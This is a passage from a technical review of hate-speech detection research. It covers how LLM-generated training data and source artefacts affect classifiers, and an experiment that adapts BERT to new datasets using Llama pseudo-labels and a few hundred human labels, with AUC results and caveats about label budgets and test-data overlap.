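Zhang and colleagues report significant average gains for every model. For the four already trained on hate speech, most of the gain was on generated text. Cardiff-RoBERTa's score on Davidson's tweets fell from 90.8 to 84.6. It had been trained on 13 English datasets, which appear to be the unified Twitter set of Antypas and Camacho-Collados. If so, its earlier score came partly from having trained on Davidson's data, and the further training reduced that advantage. Llama 3.1 8B, which started with no hate-speech training, gained as much on human posts as on generated ones.

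Generated text also brings a source artefact, because some language models write hateful posts more often than others. The judges called 3.6% of GPT-4o-mini's texts hateful and 18.7% of Llama 3.1's. Balancing the classes multiplies the odds of hate by about 6.2. If the researchers sampled at random within each class, about 19% of GPT-4o-mini's texts in the balanced set are hateful, against 59% of Llama's. A classifier that recognises Llama's style can therefore use it as evidence of hate. Zhang and colleagues found that the models' outputs partly separate when compared by meaning, which suggests that their styles are recognisable.

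Using several generators limits the harm from the artefacts of any one of them. With 10,000 training texts about five groups, using eight generators instead of one raised the average F1 by 3.9 points. Balancing the classes within each generator would remove the link between generator and class. Human readers are a poor check for artefacts, since they mistook 59% of a sample of the generated texts for human writing, and a classifier may learn patterns that they miss.

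The same pipeline can produce training data for new topics quickly. Zhang and colleagues generated 540 texts about subjects such as vaccines and the Capitol riot, and trained Cardiff-RoBERTa on them. Its F1 on a benchmark of these topics rose from 61.1 to 72.7.

### A few hundred labels from the new community

Most of these studies use different test posts and measures, so their gains cannot be ranked against each other. The experiment by Shubeli and colleagues is more useful for comparison because it tests several approaches on the same posts. They trained BERT on one of three datasets (Davidson's, HatEval or HateXplain) and adapted it to another, in all six directions. The method has these steps:

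1. Llama 3 8B labels unlabelled posts from the new dataset, and BERT trains on those for which Llama is at least 85% sure.
2. People label a batch of 200 posts from the new dataset.
3. BERT trains again from its original state on both sets of labels, with the human label taking precedence where a post has two.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the budget runs out.

The table gives the average AUC over the six directions. Rows with human labels use posts chosen at random.

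| Approach | Human labels from the new dataset | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on one other dataset | 0 | 0.672 |
| BERT retrained on its own confident answers | 0 | 0.647 |
| BERT trained on both other datasets pooled | 0 | 0.731 |
| The same pool, cut to the size of the largest single dataset | 0 | 0.725 |
| BERT trained on Llama's labels | 0 | 0.861 |
| Llama itself | 0 | 0.874 |
| BERT with human labels only | 200 | 0.765 |
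| BERT with Llama's and human labels | 200 | 0.865 |
| BERT with human labels only | 2,000 | 0.891 |
| BERT with Llama's and human labels | 2,000 | 0.899 |

Pooling the datasets raised the score by about six points, and the gain came almost entirely from more varied data rather than more data. Two hundred human labels from the new dataset raised the score more than pooling did, and the language model's labels raised it much more than either. The best combined method needed between 200 and 800 human labels, depending on the direction, to beat the best method that used none. When the posts to label were chosen well, the score reached 0.914 at 2,000 labels, but Shubeli and colleagues picked the best variant for each direction after seeing the test results. The best single rule for choosing posts reached 0.906.

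These budgets would not apply to a live platform, where hateful posts are much rarer. Between 41% and 53% of the test posts were hateful, so 200 labels probably included about 90 hateful posts. At the 0.7% rate that Tonneau and colleagues found on Twitter, annotators would have to read about 13,000 random tweets to find as many. Using a language model to pick likely posts would reduce the reading, but the topics in the sample would then depend on what the model classifies as hateful. The researchers counted each label as one unit, although each post may need several annotators, and they did not measure the cost of running the models.

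On HatEval's official test set, the combined method scored 0.657 or 0.683, depending on the first dataset, while Llama alone scored 0.763. Certain hashtags and terms occur with hate at different rates in HatEval's training and test data. BERT had adapted to posts from the training data, so it probably learned associations that did not hold in the test data. A few hundred labels from a new community can thus teach a classifier that community's artefacts, particularly if all the posts come from one search or one week.

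The gain also depends on the language model. With OLMo 1B, whose confident labels were wrong 41% of the time, the combined method scored 0.888 at 2,000 labels, no better than human labels alone. The strong results may also be somewhat too high, because the public datasets are older than the models. Between a third and three fifths of the test texts occur in the published training data of the OLMo models. Llama's training data are not public, so its overlap with the test texts is unknown.
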